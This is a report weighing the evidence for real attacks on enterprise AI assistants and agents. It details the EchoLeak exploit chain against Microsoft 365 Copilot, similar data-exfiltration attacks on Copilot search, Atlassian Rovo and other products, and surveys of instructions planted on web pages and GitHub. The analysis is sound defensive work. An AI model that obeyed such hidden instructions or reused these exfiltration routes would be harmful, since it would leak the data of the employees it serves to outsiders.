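# Evidence of real attacks on enterprise AI assistants and business agents

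## What is being attacked, and what counts as a confirmed attack

An enterprise assistant is an AI system that answers an employee's questions from the company's own mail, files and chats. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. A business agent carries out tasks with its own permissions, such as sorting support tickets or updating customer records. Both run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Researchers have shown since 2023 that outsiders can make such systems act against their users. It is harder to tell how often criminals or spies have done so, because the public record mixes laboratory work, planted text that an AI system may never have read, and real thefts.

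These systems are worth attacking because of what they can reach. An assistant usually has the same access rights as the person using it. Microsoft, for example, limits Copilot to the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user may open. A clerk's Copilot therefore cannot read the board's papers, but an attacker who gains control of the clerk's session can still reach everything the clerk can open. Agents tend to reach further, since they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, according to *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), a public catalog of attack techniques kept by the research organization MITRE.

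An agent uses software called connectors to read data or act in other systems. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes as an open standard, led by the AI company Anthropic, for linking language models to outside data and tools. Connectors often log in with an access token, a stored credential that lets one program act in another without a password.

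### From a question to an answer

When an employee asks Copilot to summarize the week's mail, Copilot first searches the employee's mail, chats and files for relevant material and adds what it finds to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The model then uses this expanded prompt to write the summary. The search relies on an index, and *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) points out that the index includes hidden text, such as email text the employee cannot see.

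An agent does this in a loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the loop into six steps:

1. The agent receives its developer's standing instructions and the user's request.
2. It may fetch documents from a store.
3. It may reason about a plan.
4. The model writes a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the values to hand to it.
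5. The software around the model executes the call.
6. The result goes back into the model's working text, and the next round begins.

If the employee had also asked the agent to add every meeting in the inbox to the calendar, it would have looped many times, reading a message, adding an entry and reading the next message.

These attacks target the text a language model works from. Conventional programs have separate channels for different kinds of input, but a language model gets one long sequence containing the developer's rules, the employee's request and perhaps forty emails from strangers, separated only by textual markers. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to this arrangement, in which no mechanism enforces the different levels of trust, so the model can treat a stranger's sentence as the user's. In Microsoft's example, Bob uses an email assistant that can read his messages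 but cannot write any, and an attacker, Eve, sends him a long email. She needs his email address to do this, but not his password.

An assistant that cannot send mail can still leak it. Microsoft (2025) explains one method, which it has since blocked in its own products. The injected text tells the model to include an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. When Bob's browser requests the image from Eve's server, it sends her the data. Data can also leak through a link that Bob clicks or a tool that writes to a public site.

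Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", identified three conditions for such theft: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a means of communicating with the outside. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same three. If any one is missing, the data can't be stolen this way, but an injection can still do other damage, such as sending Bob's colleagues a phishing link from his account.

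Many prompt injections have no serious consequences. For example, a model might follow a hidden instruction to write the weekly summary in rhyme. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact. This is a sensible rule, but many tallies of "prompt injection attacks" do not apply it.

### Four routes

**Indirect prompt injection** is an attack specific to language models. The attacker puts a payload (the text meant to cause the harmful action) into an email, web page, shared document or résumé and waits for a system to read it. White text on a white background hides the payload from people, but a plain text file can carry one too. EchoLeak, which researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, is a demonstration of indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. This matters for a customer-service agent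 open to the public and much less for an assistant that only employees can use.

**Stolen agent credentials.** An attacker can bypass the model by stealing the agent's access token and using it to copy any customer database records the agent was allowed to read. The thieves in the 2025 Salesloft Drift case worked this way. A filter for malicious prompts can't detect this kind of attack because it involves no prompt.

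**A conventional flaw in the agent's software**, outside the model itself, can let an attacker run code on the server, which may expose both the agent's data and its access tokens. Brodt and colleagues exclude such cases from what they call promptware, malware triggered by a prompt, because the attacker never exploits the model. They concede that the outcome can be much the same.

Developers build agents partly from components that strangers have published. An attacker can publish a **malicious package or connector**, or slip code into a trusted one. If a company installs it, the attacker doesn't have to break in. A connector that handles outgoing mail can copy all of it.

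The number of "AI attacks" depends a good deal on whether the definition includes attacks that used a stolen token or a buggy web server. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) sets out a working scheme for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its "AI under attack" category includes prompt injection, supply-chain compromise and the compromise of infrastructure that affects AI systems. A broad definition like this is more useful than a narrow one to a company deciding what to protect. But a count based on it is poor evidence of how well prompt injection works for criminals, because hardly any of the thefts counted may have involved injection. Each case should therefore be listed with how the attacker got in.

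Raunak and Cihon put misuse and malfunction in a separate category, in which AI is the instrument or the cause of the harm. One of their examples is a state actor that uses several accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. The cases examined here exclude both attacks made with AI and systems that malfunction. The test is whether the attacker targeted the victim's AI system. A fraudster who drafts phishing mail with a chatbot has not attacked the recipient's AI unless the mail also carries a payload for the recipient's assistant.

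### A scale for the evidence

Cases differ in how much of the story anyone has shown to be true. Five levels are enough to keep them apart.

| Level | What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers made an attack work on their own accounts or with permission | A write-up that others can repeat |
| 1 | An outsider left a payload in public | The payload itself |
| 2 | A payload reached a real business system | A mail log, a quarantine record, an uploaded file |
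| 3 | A real system obeyed | A record of the answer it gave or the tool call it made |
| 4 | An identified victim came to harm | Confirmation from the victim, the vendor or an investigator |

Level 0 is a demonstration, levels 1 and 2 are attempts, and level 4 is a confirmed attack. Level 3 falls between an attempt and a confirmed attack because a system followed an outsider's instructions, but nobody has named a victim or established a loss. The wording of the levels best fits attacks that use hidden instructions. For a stolen token, "obeyed" means the other system accepted the token, and for a malicious package, it means the company's machines ran the code.

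The levels measure how strong the proof of an attack is, not how severe the attack is. A minor attack can be confirmed, while a flaw that would have given attackers access to every mailbox in a company may have been shown only in a demonstration.

A hypothetical case shows how reports can overstate the level of an attack. A security firm finds a line of white text on a small parts supplier's website, instructing any AI system that reads the page to send recent invoices to an outside address. This is level 1. The firm then builds its own purchasing agent and points it at the page, and the agent sends out some dummy invoices. This is level 0, because the account and the invoices belonged to the firm. A press release combines the two findings under the heading "Attackers use AI agents to steal invoices", and a trade site reports a wave of thefts, which would be level 4. Both of the firm's findings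 are accurate, but no company has lost an invoice, and nobody knows whether a customer's agent ever opened the page. Establishing level 3 would require the records of a real customer's agent.

In April 2026, Google searched an archive of public web pages for injected instructions and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and small experiments, with few signs that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published. This is a level 1 finding because an archive of pages cannot show what any AI system did after reading them. But AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and gave Google's researchers as the source. A week later, *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) cited Google and the security company Forcepoint for the claim that attackers were now carrying out such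 injections against production AI systems, although Google's scan had not found this.

Other standards measure something slightly different. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique in its catalog a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown in research, "Demonstrated" as having worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" as used by a real attacker in a real incident. Because the label applies to the technique, a single incident is enough for a "Realized" rating, even if it did little harm. In its 2026 data, MITRE gives that rating to the acquisition of public AI artifacts, which can mean little more than downloading an open model.

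The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applies a stricter test to its catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* does not count scanning, security research or proof-of-concept code as exploitation. It does count failed attempts, including attacks on honeypots, the decoy machines that defenders set up to attract intruders. A flaw can therefore enter the catalog without a victim, on evidence equivalent to level 2. Each entry also needs an identification number from the public register of software vulnerabilities. A stolen token is not a software vulnerability, so the catalog cannot cover token theft, one of the four routes.

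Incident collections use even looser criteria. *The Promptware Kill Chain* analyzes thirty-six "incidents/studies" in one table, with columns for the date, the target and each stage of the attack, but none for whether the attacker was a researcher or a criminal. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* includes real breaches, published vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and the findings of hired testers. It also includes an entry for every probe in garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses. The dataset's total is therefore useless as a count of attacks, though its entries are labeled by category and users can filter them.

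### Who produces the evidence

An assistant's vendor sees the most, because it can hold records of what the system retrieved, what the model answered and which tools it called. Those records separate level 2 from level 3. Vendors also see payloads arrive. Microsoft (2026) announced in July 2026 that its mail security product would detect prompt injections in customers' email and quarantine those identified with high confidence. But a vendor has little reason to announce attacks that succeeded against its own product, and it gains from announcing those it stopped. General statements from people close to a product also need careful reading. Office 365 for IT Pros writes that attackers started using prompt injections against Copilot soon after its introduction, which on its own could mean level 2, 3 or 4.

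Security firms collect telemetry, or activity records, from their customers' systems and employ many of the researchers who find flaws, but they also sell the remedies. Freestone is chief strategy officer at Kiteworks, a data-protection company, and the article recommends controls at the data layer. This commercial interest is a reason to check the finding behind the claim, though it does not make the claim false. In this case, the finding was weaker than the claim.

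Victims know best what they lost, but they may not know how they lost it. A company can discover that its customer records are for sale but have no log connecting the theft to an agent. It also has legal and commercial reasons to say little unless the law requires disclosure or the thief makes the theft public.

Academics work almost entirely at level 0. Wang and colleagues gathered 78 papers on prompt injection attacks and defenses published up to October 2025. Academics can advance their careers by finding new attacks that work. Their research shows which attacks are possible, often with precise success rates, but it isn't meant to count real attacks.

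Government confirmations are valuable because governments can collect reports from many victims and have less to sell. But governments are also slow, and in May 2026 NIST was still presenting its categories of AI incidents as proposals.

Practitioners put prompt injection first in the August 2026 list of risks to language-model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten if ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP argues that the count understates the risk because companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried it.

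OWASP (2026) describes the incident data as thousands of "real-world AI security incidents", while ReversingLabs (2026), a software security company, says the 7,714 records come from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. A vulnerability record shows that somebody found a flaw, but separate evidence is needed to show that anyone used it against a company.

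## EchoLeak and the flaws that researchers found first

EchoLeak, one of the best-documented flaws in an enterprise assistant, let an outsider take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. It is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, found it after about three months of reverse engineering Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives the rest of the timeline, as told by Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, and Aim waited until the flaw was fully closed before publishing on 11 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates the final patch to May. Gruss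 thought five months was very slow for such a fix and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

### From an email to a leak

Microsoft runs a classifier that tries to catch injected instructions before Copilot's model reads them. Aim got past it by writing the email's instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, adds that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real-world injections are scarce.

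The email has no effect until Copilot's search retrieves it in response to an employee's question. Ravia, who leads the team that found the flaw, assumes that the search software converts each passage into a point in a space of meanings and fetches the passages whose points are nearest to the question. A short email would have only one point, so it would be close to few questions. Aim therefore sent a long email, which the software would cut into pieces. Each piece had a heading on a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave, with the same instructions underneath. If an employee asked Copilot about parental leave, the search could retrieve the attacker's text along with the company's real policy.

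Those instructions told the model to choose the most sensitive item in its working text and put it into a web address. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. Aim used an image instead of a link so the employee didn't have to click. Copilot's page may load images only from a list of approved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked. The employee's browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using the address that contained the stolen text. Another instruction told the "recipient" never to refer to the email, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source.

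The leak could include anything in the model's context at that moment. Ravia lists the contents as the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's files and mail, and preloaded details such as the user's name.

Aim called this a zero-click attack. The victim doesn't have to click anything, but still has to ask Copilot something. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* points out that in Aim's own video, the victim sends Copilot a message on a subject that the email mentions. Gruss left this step out when describing the attack to Goldman, saying that Copilot scans mail in the background and then acts. An attacker could make Copilot more likely to retrieve the email but couldn't choose when that happened.

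Aim's accounts also differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, mentions two settings that might have helped: labels that restrict sensitive data and an option to exclude external email from Copilot. According to both pages, most organizations using Copilot were probably exposed.

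The newer the attack was, the less likely it is that somebody else could have found it earlier. Ravia presents it as the first practical attack on a language-model application that adversaries could weaponize. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of a trick already seen in a dozen products, and sees no need for Aim's new term, "LLM scope violation". Willison seems right that the general trick was known, but the particular route through Microsoft's defenses was new and took specialists months to find, so a criminal who knew the trick would still have had most of the work to do.

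Summaries of EchoLeak often misread an academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), by Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University. They did not discover the flaw themselves and credit Aim Labs with finding it. The paper's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, which a hurried reader could take to mean a real theft. The product was in daily use, but the attack was Aim's proof of concept, which puts it at level 0.

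### The basis for "not exploited"

Microsoft, Aim and CISA have all said publicly that they knew of no attack using EchoLeak, but these statements mostly rely on Microsoft's own account.

Microsoft's advisory lists exploitation as "No". exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which otherwise contains only a severity score, a one-sentence description, a forecast that exploitation is "less likely", and a note that Microsoft has fully fixed the problem and customers need do nothing. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report had let the company address the issue "before our customers were impacted". Neither the advisory nor the statement specifies whether Microsoft searched any records, which ones it searched, or how far back it went.

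Aim could not check for itself whether any customers had been affected, because it could see its own tests and perhaps its clients' systems, but not the Copilot records of every other company. Ravia writes that Aim Labs is "not aware of any customers being impacted" and later passes on Microsoft's assurance that nobody was affected.

Although CISA looks like an independent source, it rated EchoLeak "Exploitation: none" on 11 June 2025, within an hour of the vulnerability record going public, according to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the record, dates the rating to 14 June. By then CISA had revised a different field, raising the technical impact from partial to total.

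An hour is too short to investigate a worldwide cloud service, but the rating doesn't require an investigation. CISA (2022) defines "none" as no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept, based on the information available at the time. The scheme has no "unknown" value, so analysts pick the most reasonable assumption. The guide lists the vendor's own notice as the first place to look for reports of exploitation, so CISA probably based its "none" rating for EchoLeak on Microsoft's "No".

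CISA handled other Copilot flaws the same way. It entered a rating of "none" three days after publication for the flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) and four days after publication for the one in GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026). No one seems to revisit these entries. Ravia's article describes the whole EchoLeak chain, which arguably makes it a public proof of concept, but EchoLeak's rating was still "none" in November 2026.

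The EPSS score in these records can mislead in the other direction, because someone who saw it alone might suppose that attacks were under way. EPSS is an automated forecast of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. OpenCVE's history lists EchoLeak at about 0.1% in July 2025. By 16 November 2026, GCVE listed it at 7.2%, higher than roughly 94% of all scored flaws, although Microsoft had fixed it a year and a half earlier.

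The record exists because of a change in policy. Cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws they had repaired on their own servers, since customers had nothing to install. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft committed to publishing an entry for every critical cloud flaw anyway. Without that policy, outsiders might have had only Aim's word that EchoLeak existed. The policy includes no commitment to search for past victims. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes a review after each repair, but the review's stated purpose is to identify issues and improve Microsoft's processes.

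Microsoft could have looked for earlier attacks, and it was better placed to do so than most victims of data theft. The email sat on its mail servers, Copilot produced the answer on its machines, and a Teams server made the final request to the attacker. Microsoft might have found an earlier attacker by searching for Copilot answers containing the odd link format, or for requests from Copilot pages that sent Teams to unfamiliar sites. The search would have had to cover the months before January 2025 as well as the months of repair, and allow for variants, since Aim reported several chains and Microsoft found more problems itself. It is not public whether the logs went back that far.

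Microsoft's denial still makes widespread abuse of EchoLeak unlikely, because the company had the best view of the evidence and a false denial would badly damage it if a victim later came forward. The denial is weaker evidence against a single careful theft, because nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether it was based on a thorough search or only on a lack of complaints.

### Demonstrations on other products

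Two months after EchoLeak, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, the startup Zenity showed a batch of similar attacks. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes five of them:

- A file shared with a ChatGPT user made the assistant hunt through the user's Google Drive for access keys and send them out.
- Google's Gemini gave the attacker's bank account when the user asked for a customer's.
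- A planted support case caused Salesforce's Einstein to change the email addresses on all cases, so that customers' replies would go through the attacker's server.
- Cursor, a coding tool, collected passwords and keys on the instructions of a planted ticket.
- A customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio gave up a company's entire customer database.

Zenity also found more than 3,000 internet-facing Copilot Studio agents and hundreds of Salesforce systems with the automation that the Einstein attack needs. These figures count systems that an attacker could target, not victims.

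Zenity reported that the makers of ChatGPT and Copilot Studio had fixed the flaws in those products, and that the other vendors had declined to fix theirs. Salesforce and Google disputed this in comments to SecurityWeek. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July, and Google said new layers of defense dealt with this type of attack. Google added that prompt injection was largely academic research into hypothetical attacks, and that attackers were rarely seen using it.

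That remark is broader than most vendor statements, which cover one flaw at a time. Google runs one of the world's largest mail services as well as Gemini, so it sees much of what strangers send to companies. But it gave no count or time period, and it was responding to a story about a weakness in its own product. By saying "rarely", Google also conceded that it had seen some hostile use. Its scan of public web pages in April 2026 suggested the same.

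Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published by the data-security company on 15 June, a year after EchoLeak, describes an attack that gets data out of Copilot by a similar route. It targets the search page of Copilot's enterprise edition. The attacker sends the employee a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contains instructions. One click opens the search page, and Copilot treats the instructions as the employee's own request. It searches the mailbox and writes an answer that contains an image. Microsoft's safeguard disarms such images only once the answer is complete. The browser displays the answer as Copilot writes it, so it has already requested the image by then. The request goes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was on the list of approved sites and would fetch an outside address on demand, as Teams had in 2025. Microsoft had written in July 2025 that it blocks known exfiltration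 methods with fixed rules, but such rules don't help against a route that nobody has reported yet.

Varonis warns that the method could reach anything the employee can open. The attack it published takes the subject line of one email, which could contain a login code. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical but scores it 6.5, partly because the attack requires a click. Its exploitation field again reads "No". CISA also recorded exploitation as "none" on 6 June, as Arawa's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows, nine days before Varonis publicly explained the attack. Varonis does not say whether the method has been used in a real attack.

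In August 2026 two firms published separate attacks on Rovo, the assistant of the software company Atlassian. Rovo searches the company's task tracker, Jira, and its shared document system, Confluence. It can also read outside services such as Slack and Microsoft 365 if a customer connects them. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which an employee uploads a file found online and asks Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the file makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to a web address and then open that address. The attack worked even when Rovo's web search was switched off for the whole organization, because that setting did not disable the tool that opens web addresses. PromptArmor calls this attack zero-click too. The Hacker News (2026) objects that the victim has to give Rovo the poisoned file and then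 make a request, and says the accurate claim is only that Rovo sends the data out without asking for approval.

The second attack, in Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), works through a link, much as SearchLeak does. The researcher who found it used it to extract a private access key from a Confluence page. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July, a month before Varonis published, and paid a $6,000 reward. Atlassian's five-word summary on the bug-bounty report, loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter*, does not mention exploitation. Neither Rovo flaw has a number in the public register, so there is no official entry where Atlassian or CISA could have recorded whether it had been exploited.

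| Product and flaw | Finder | Published | What the user must do | Vendor on exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Aim Labs | 11 June 2025 | Ask Copilot about a topic the email covers | "No"; customers unaffected |
| Google Gemini | Zenity | August 2025 | Ask for a customer's bank account | Rare in general; nothing on this flaw |
| Salesforce Einstein | Zenity | August 2025 | Nothing, if the system handles new cases automatically | Fixed; no comment on use |
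| Copilot enterprise search, SearchLeak | Varonis | 15 June 2026 | Click a link | "No" |
| Atlassian Rovo, uploaded file | PromptArmor | 5 August 2026 | Upload a file and make a request | None found |
| Atlassian Rovo, RovoBlast | Varonis | 7 August 2026 | Click a link | None found |

A demonstration proves that an attack worked against a product as it stood on a certain date. If the vendor then issues a fix, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, that confirms the finder did not exaggerate the basic flaw. Neither shows who else knew of it. Aim's work can't show whether a spy service had read somebody's mail through Copilot in 2024, and it gives no reason to think that one had.

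Publishing the details of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and RovoBlast gave criminals little help, because the vendors run these services themselves and had already fixed them for every customer. Publication usually helps criminals more, because many customers are slow to install a fix and the report shows attackers what to try on them. The main risk with these three flaws was that criminals had found them independently and used them before the fix.

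PromptArmor, by contrast, published the uploaded-file attack on Rovo on 5 August, while it still worked. Atlassian switches Rovo on by default for paying customers. PromptArmor had reported the attack to Atlassian on 23 May, received thanks and a case number two days later, and heard nothing more after two reminders. Three days after publication, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. It found no evidence of real use in either firm's report, but warned that this did not mean none had occurred.

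## Hidden instructions found on public web pages

Public web pages are the easiest place to look for payloads planted by real outsiders, because anyone can download an archive of the web and search it. Several teams did so in 2026 and found thousands of instructions addressed to AI systems, all of which are level 1 evidence.

Google ran its April 2026 search on Common Crawl, a public archive that releases monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Software first picked out pages with well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fit the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

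Most of the hidden instructions had harmless or self-serving aims. Pranksters told visiting assistants to change their tone, and some site owners asked for extra context in AI summaries. Others told assistants to promote their business, in one case with an elaborate prompt that seemed to come from automated marketing software. Some instructions were meant to keep AI systems away, and one was meant to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

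A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Some of these instructions directed the AI to collect credentials and email them to a given address. Google judged the example it published to be an experiment by the website's author. Other pages contained instructions to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used researchers' published data-theft prompts at scale.

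### How common they are

Google gave no counts. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide the best figures in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers). Their list of 3,963 telltale phrases produced 27,860 matches. After checking these, partly in groups of near-identical cases, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million and 11 hosts per million.

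A site owner can put the same instruction on every page, so the page count can be much higher than the host count. One template, an instruction for the AI to send its user to a particular site, appeared on 359 pages of a single host. Another, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts.

Khodayari and colleagues also collected 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines. These help describe the payloads but cannot be used to calculate a rate, because the team retrieved only responses that matched its search phrases. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, puts the open web's rate at roughly 13 per million pages by dividing all 15,387 instructions, including these, by the Common Crawl total. Counting only the instructions found in Common Crawl gives about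 10 per million addresses.

More than half of the instructions in the combined collection were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, often by asking any AI to include a certain phrase in its reply. An instruction can belong to more than one group. Site operators had placed about four fifths of the Common Crawl instructions. Many of these operators were defending their own pages against scrapers, the programs that copy web content in bulk, so "attacker" doesn't describe them well.

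Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, were meant to extract data. Nine targeted the AI system's own standing instructions, and four targeted secrets such as access keys. One published example is a request for a copy of the AI's prompt data and a limerick about cheese.

Just over half of the collected instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. An assistant that is given only the page's text would not receive those instructions.

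It is less clear whether malicious instructions are becoming more common. Google repeated its search on several snapshots and reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no count for either month. The increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also did not say whether it had adjusted for the snapshots' different sizes, or whether it was counting pages or sites. If it was counting pages, one site owner could have added hundreds by pasting a line into the site's template.

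Nakibly and Babo report growth as a rate, which is more useful. On GitHub, hidden text addressed to AI systems rose from 7.0 to 15.4 findings per million new items in four months, while GitHub itself grew by 55%. Even this increase is weak evidence of attacks, because two thirds of all their findings were notes that software projects had left for their own agents.

### Whether models obey them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to such pages. They chose 100 distinct instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read every answer from the 5,200 trials.

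Small models obeyed the planted instruction in 8% of the plain-text trials. The average for all 13 models was 3.9% on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and on snapshots, and 0.2% on full responses. Summaries of the study tend to compare the small models' 8% with the all-model averages of 0.2–1.1%, which overstates the drop from plain text. The researchers attribute the drop to signs in the HTML code that a passage is hidden, which are removed when the page is converted to plain text.

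Some of the low rates reflect errors rather than models not following the hidden instructions. HTML code and full responses are long and exceeded some models' input limits. About a fifth of the HTML trials and a quarter of the full-response trials ended in an error. But snapshots caused errors in only 3.5% of trials, and models still followed the instructions just 1.1% of the time, so errors don't seem to explain most of the drop.

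These trials are level 0 because the researchers ran them on their own models. They counted a model as obeying even if it only answered in German because the page told it to. Nobody tested whether it would also send a file or make a payment, so the 8% does not measure how often theft would succeed.

### Pages that ask for money or secrets

Security companies have used telemetry from their own products to look for the more dangerous payloads. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, identifies 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing instructions and describes 12 cases in detail.

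The most convincing attack was a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. In hidden text, the page's author told any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts in the page's code, including zero-size text, encoded text and the same command in several languages. The author had labeled the attempts by layer and method.

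Whoever wrote that page had a product to sell and an obvious reason to fool an ad reviewer, so the page is better evidence of criminal intent than a prank about poetry. But it is still level 1, because Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an ad checker in use.

Unit 42's severity ratings can make other cases look worse than they are. The team rates each payload by the harm it would do if it worked, because defenders can rarely tell which ones succeed. So a hidden one-line comment telling an AI to delete its database is rated "critical", while the scam page is rated "high".

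Unit 42 also published percentages without totals. Attackers aimed to produce irrelevant output in 28.6% of its detections, to destroy data in 14.2% and to get past content moderation in 9.5%. These shares almost exactly match six, three and two cases out of 21, but a sample of thousands could also produce them.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten live web pages that the security company Forcepoint found by watching for four stock phrases. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, including the link and the buttons to press. Unit 42 had described the same site seven weeks earlier, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice. Another page directed agents to a donation link, and a third contained a command to delete what looked like a backup folder.

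Several of the ten payloads look milder than their labels. Sewani lists one as API key theft, but its text also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is the secret string players must find, so the page may well belong to a puzzle. Another payload is in a code comment labeled "AI funnies". Sewani interprets this as cover in case somebody inspects the page, but the payload seems more likely to be a joke.

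Sewani also takes the reuse of similar wording across sites as a sign of organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions they collected, but they say their data do not show coordination. Website owners can copy a joke or an anti-scraping line from one another without coordinating.

Zscaler, another security company, found stronger signs of organized fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler documented. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both campaigns, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them, which pranksters seldom do.

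### What the searches get wrong

A search for stock phrases mostly finds people discussing prompt injection. Tutorials, news stories and security reports all quote the phrases that attackers use. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands in it. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their Common Crawl matches. The problem was worse on GitHub, where programmers often discuss security. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of posts for 3,721 phrases, and 116 of the 123 candidates left after some automatic filtering were false positives. Many contained ordinary English such as "return exactly", and others were vulnerability reports quoting a payload.

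The same method misses attackers who avoid the stock phrases. The EchoLeak email, for example, addressed its instructions to a human reader and never mentioned AI. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their search may also miss disguised instructions and those in languages other than English, and that it cannot detect text inside images. Their count is therefore a lower limit, and human review cannot recover the missed cases because reviewers see only what the phrase list has already caught.

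For their main study, Nakibly and Babo therefore looked for hidden text regardless of its wording. They examined 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments. AI models sorted the hidden text, and people then reviewed every item that wasn't a standard template. The models were poor at identifying intent. The reviewers confirmed 32 of the 1,019 remaining items that the models had labeled as attacks, and they found 11 more attacks under another label.

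The 43 attacks amount to one in 3.3 million items, but many were more careful than anything in the web studies. Nineteen tried to steal the agent's secrets. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine used the names of that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up. One needed no technical language. It was a request to give a small game bot a new command that would secretly award a million points to the person asking.

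These GitHub attacks come closer to level 2 than a payload on an ordinary web page does, because anyone can file an issue, and it goes straight into the queue that the project's own agent may be reading. Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by replaying all 43 offline, rather than relying on records from those agents. A small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After the hidden comments were removed, none of the five models tested carried out any of the attacks.

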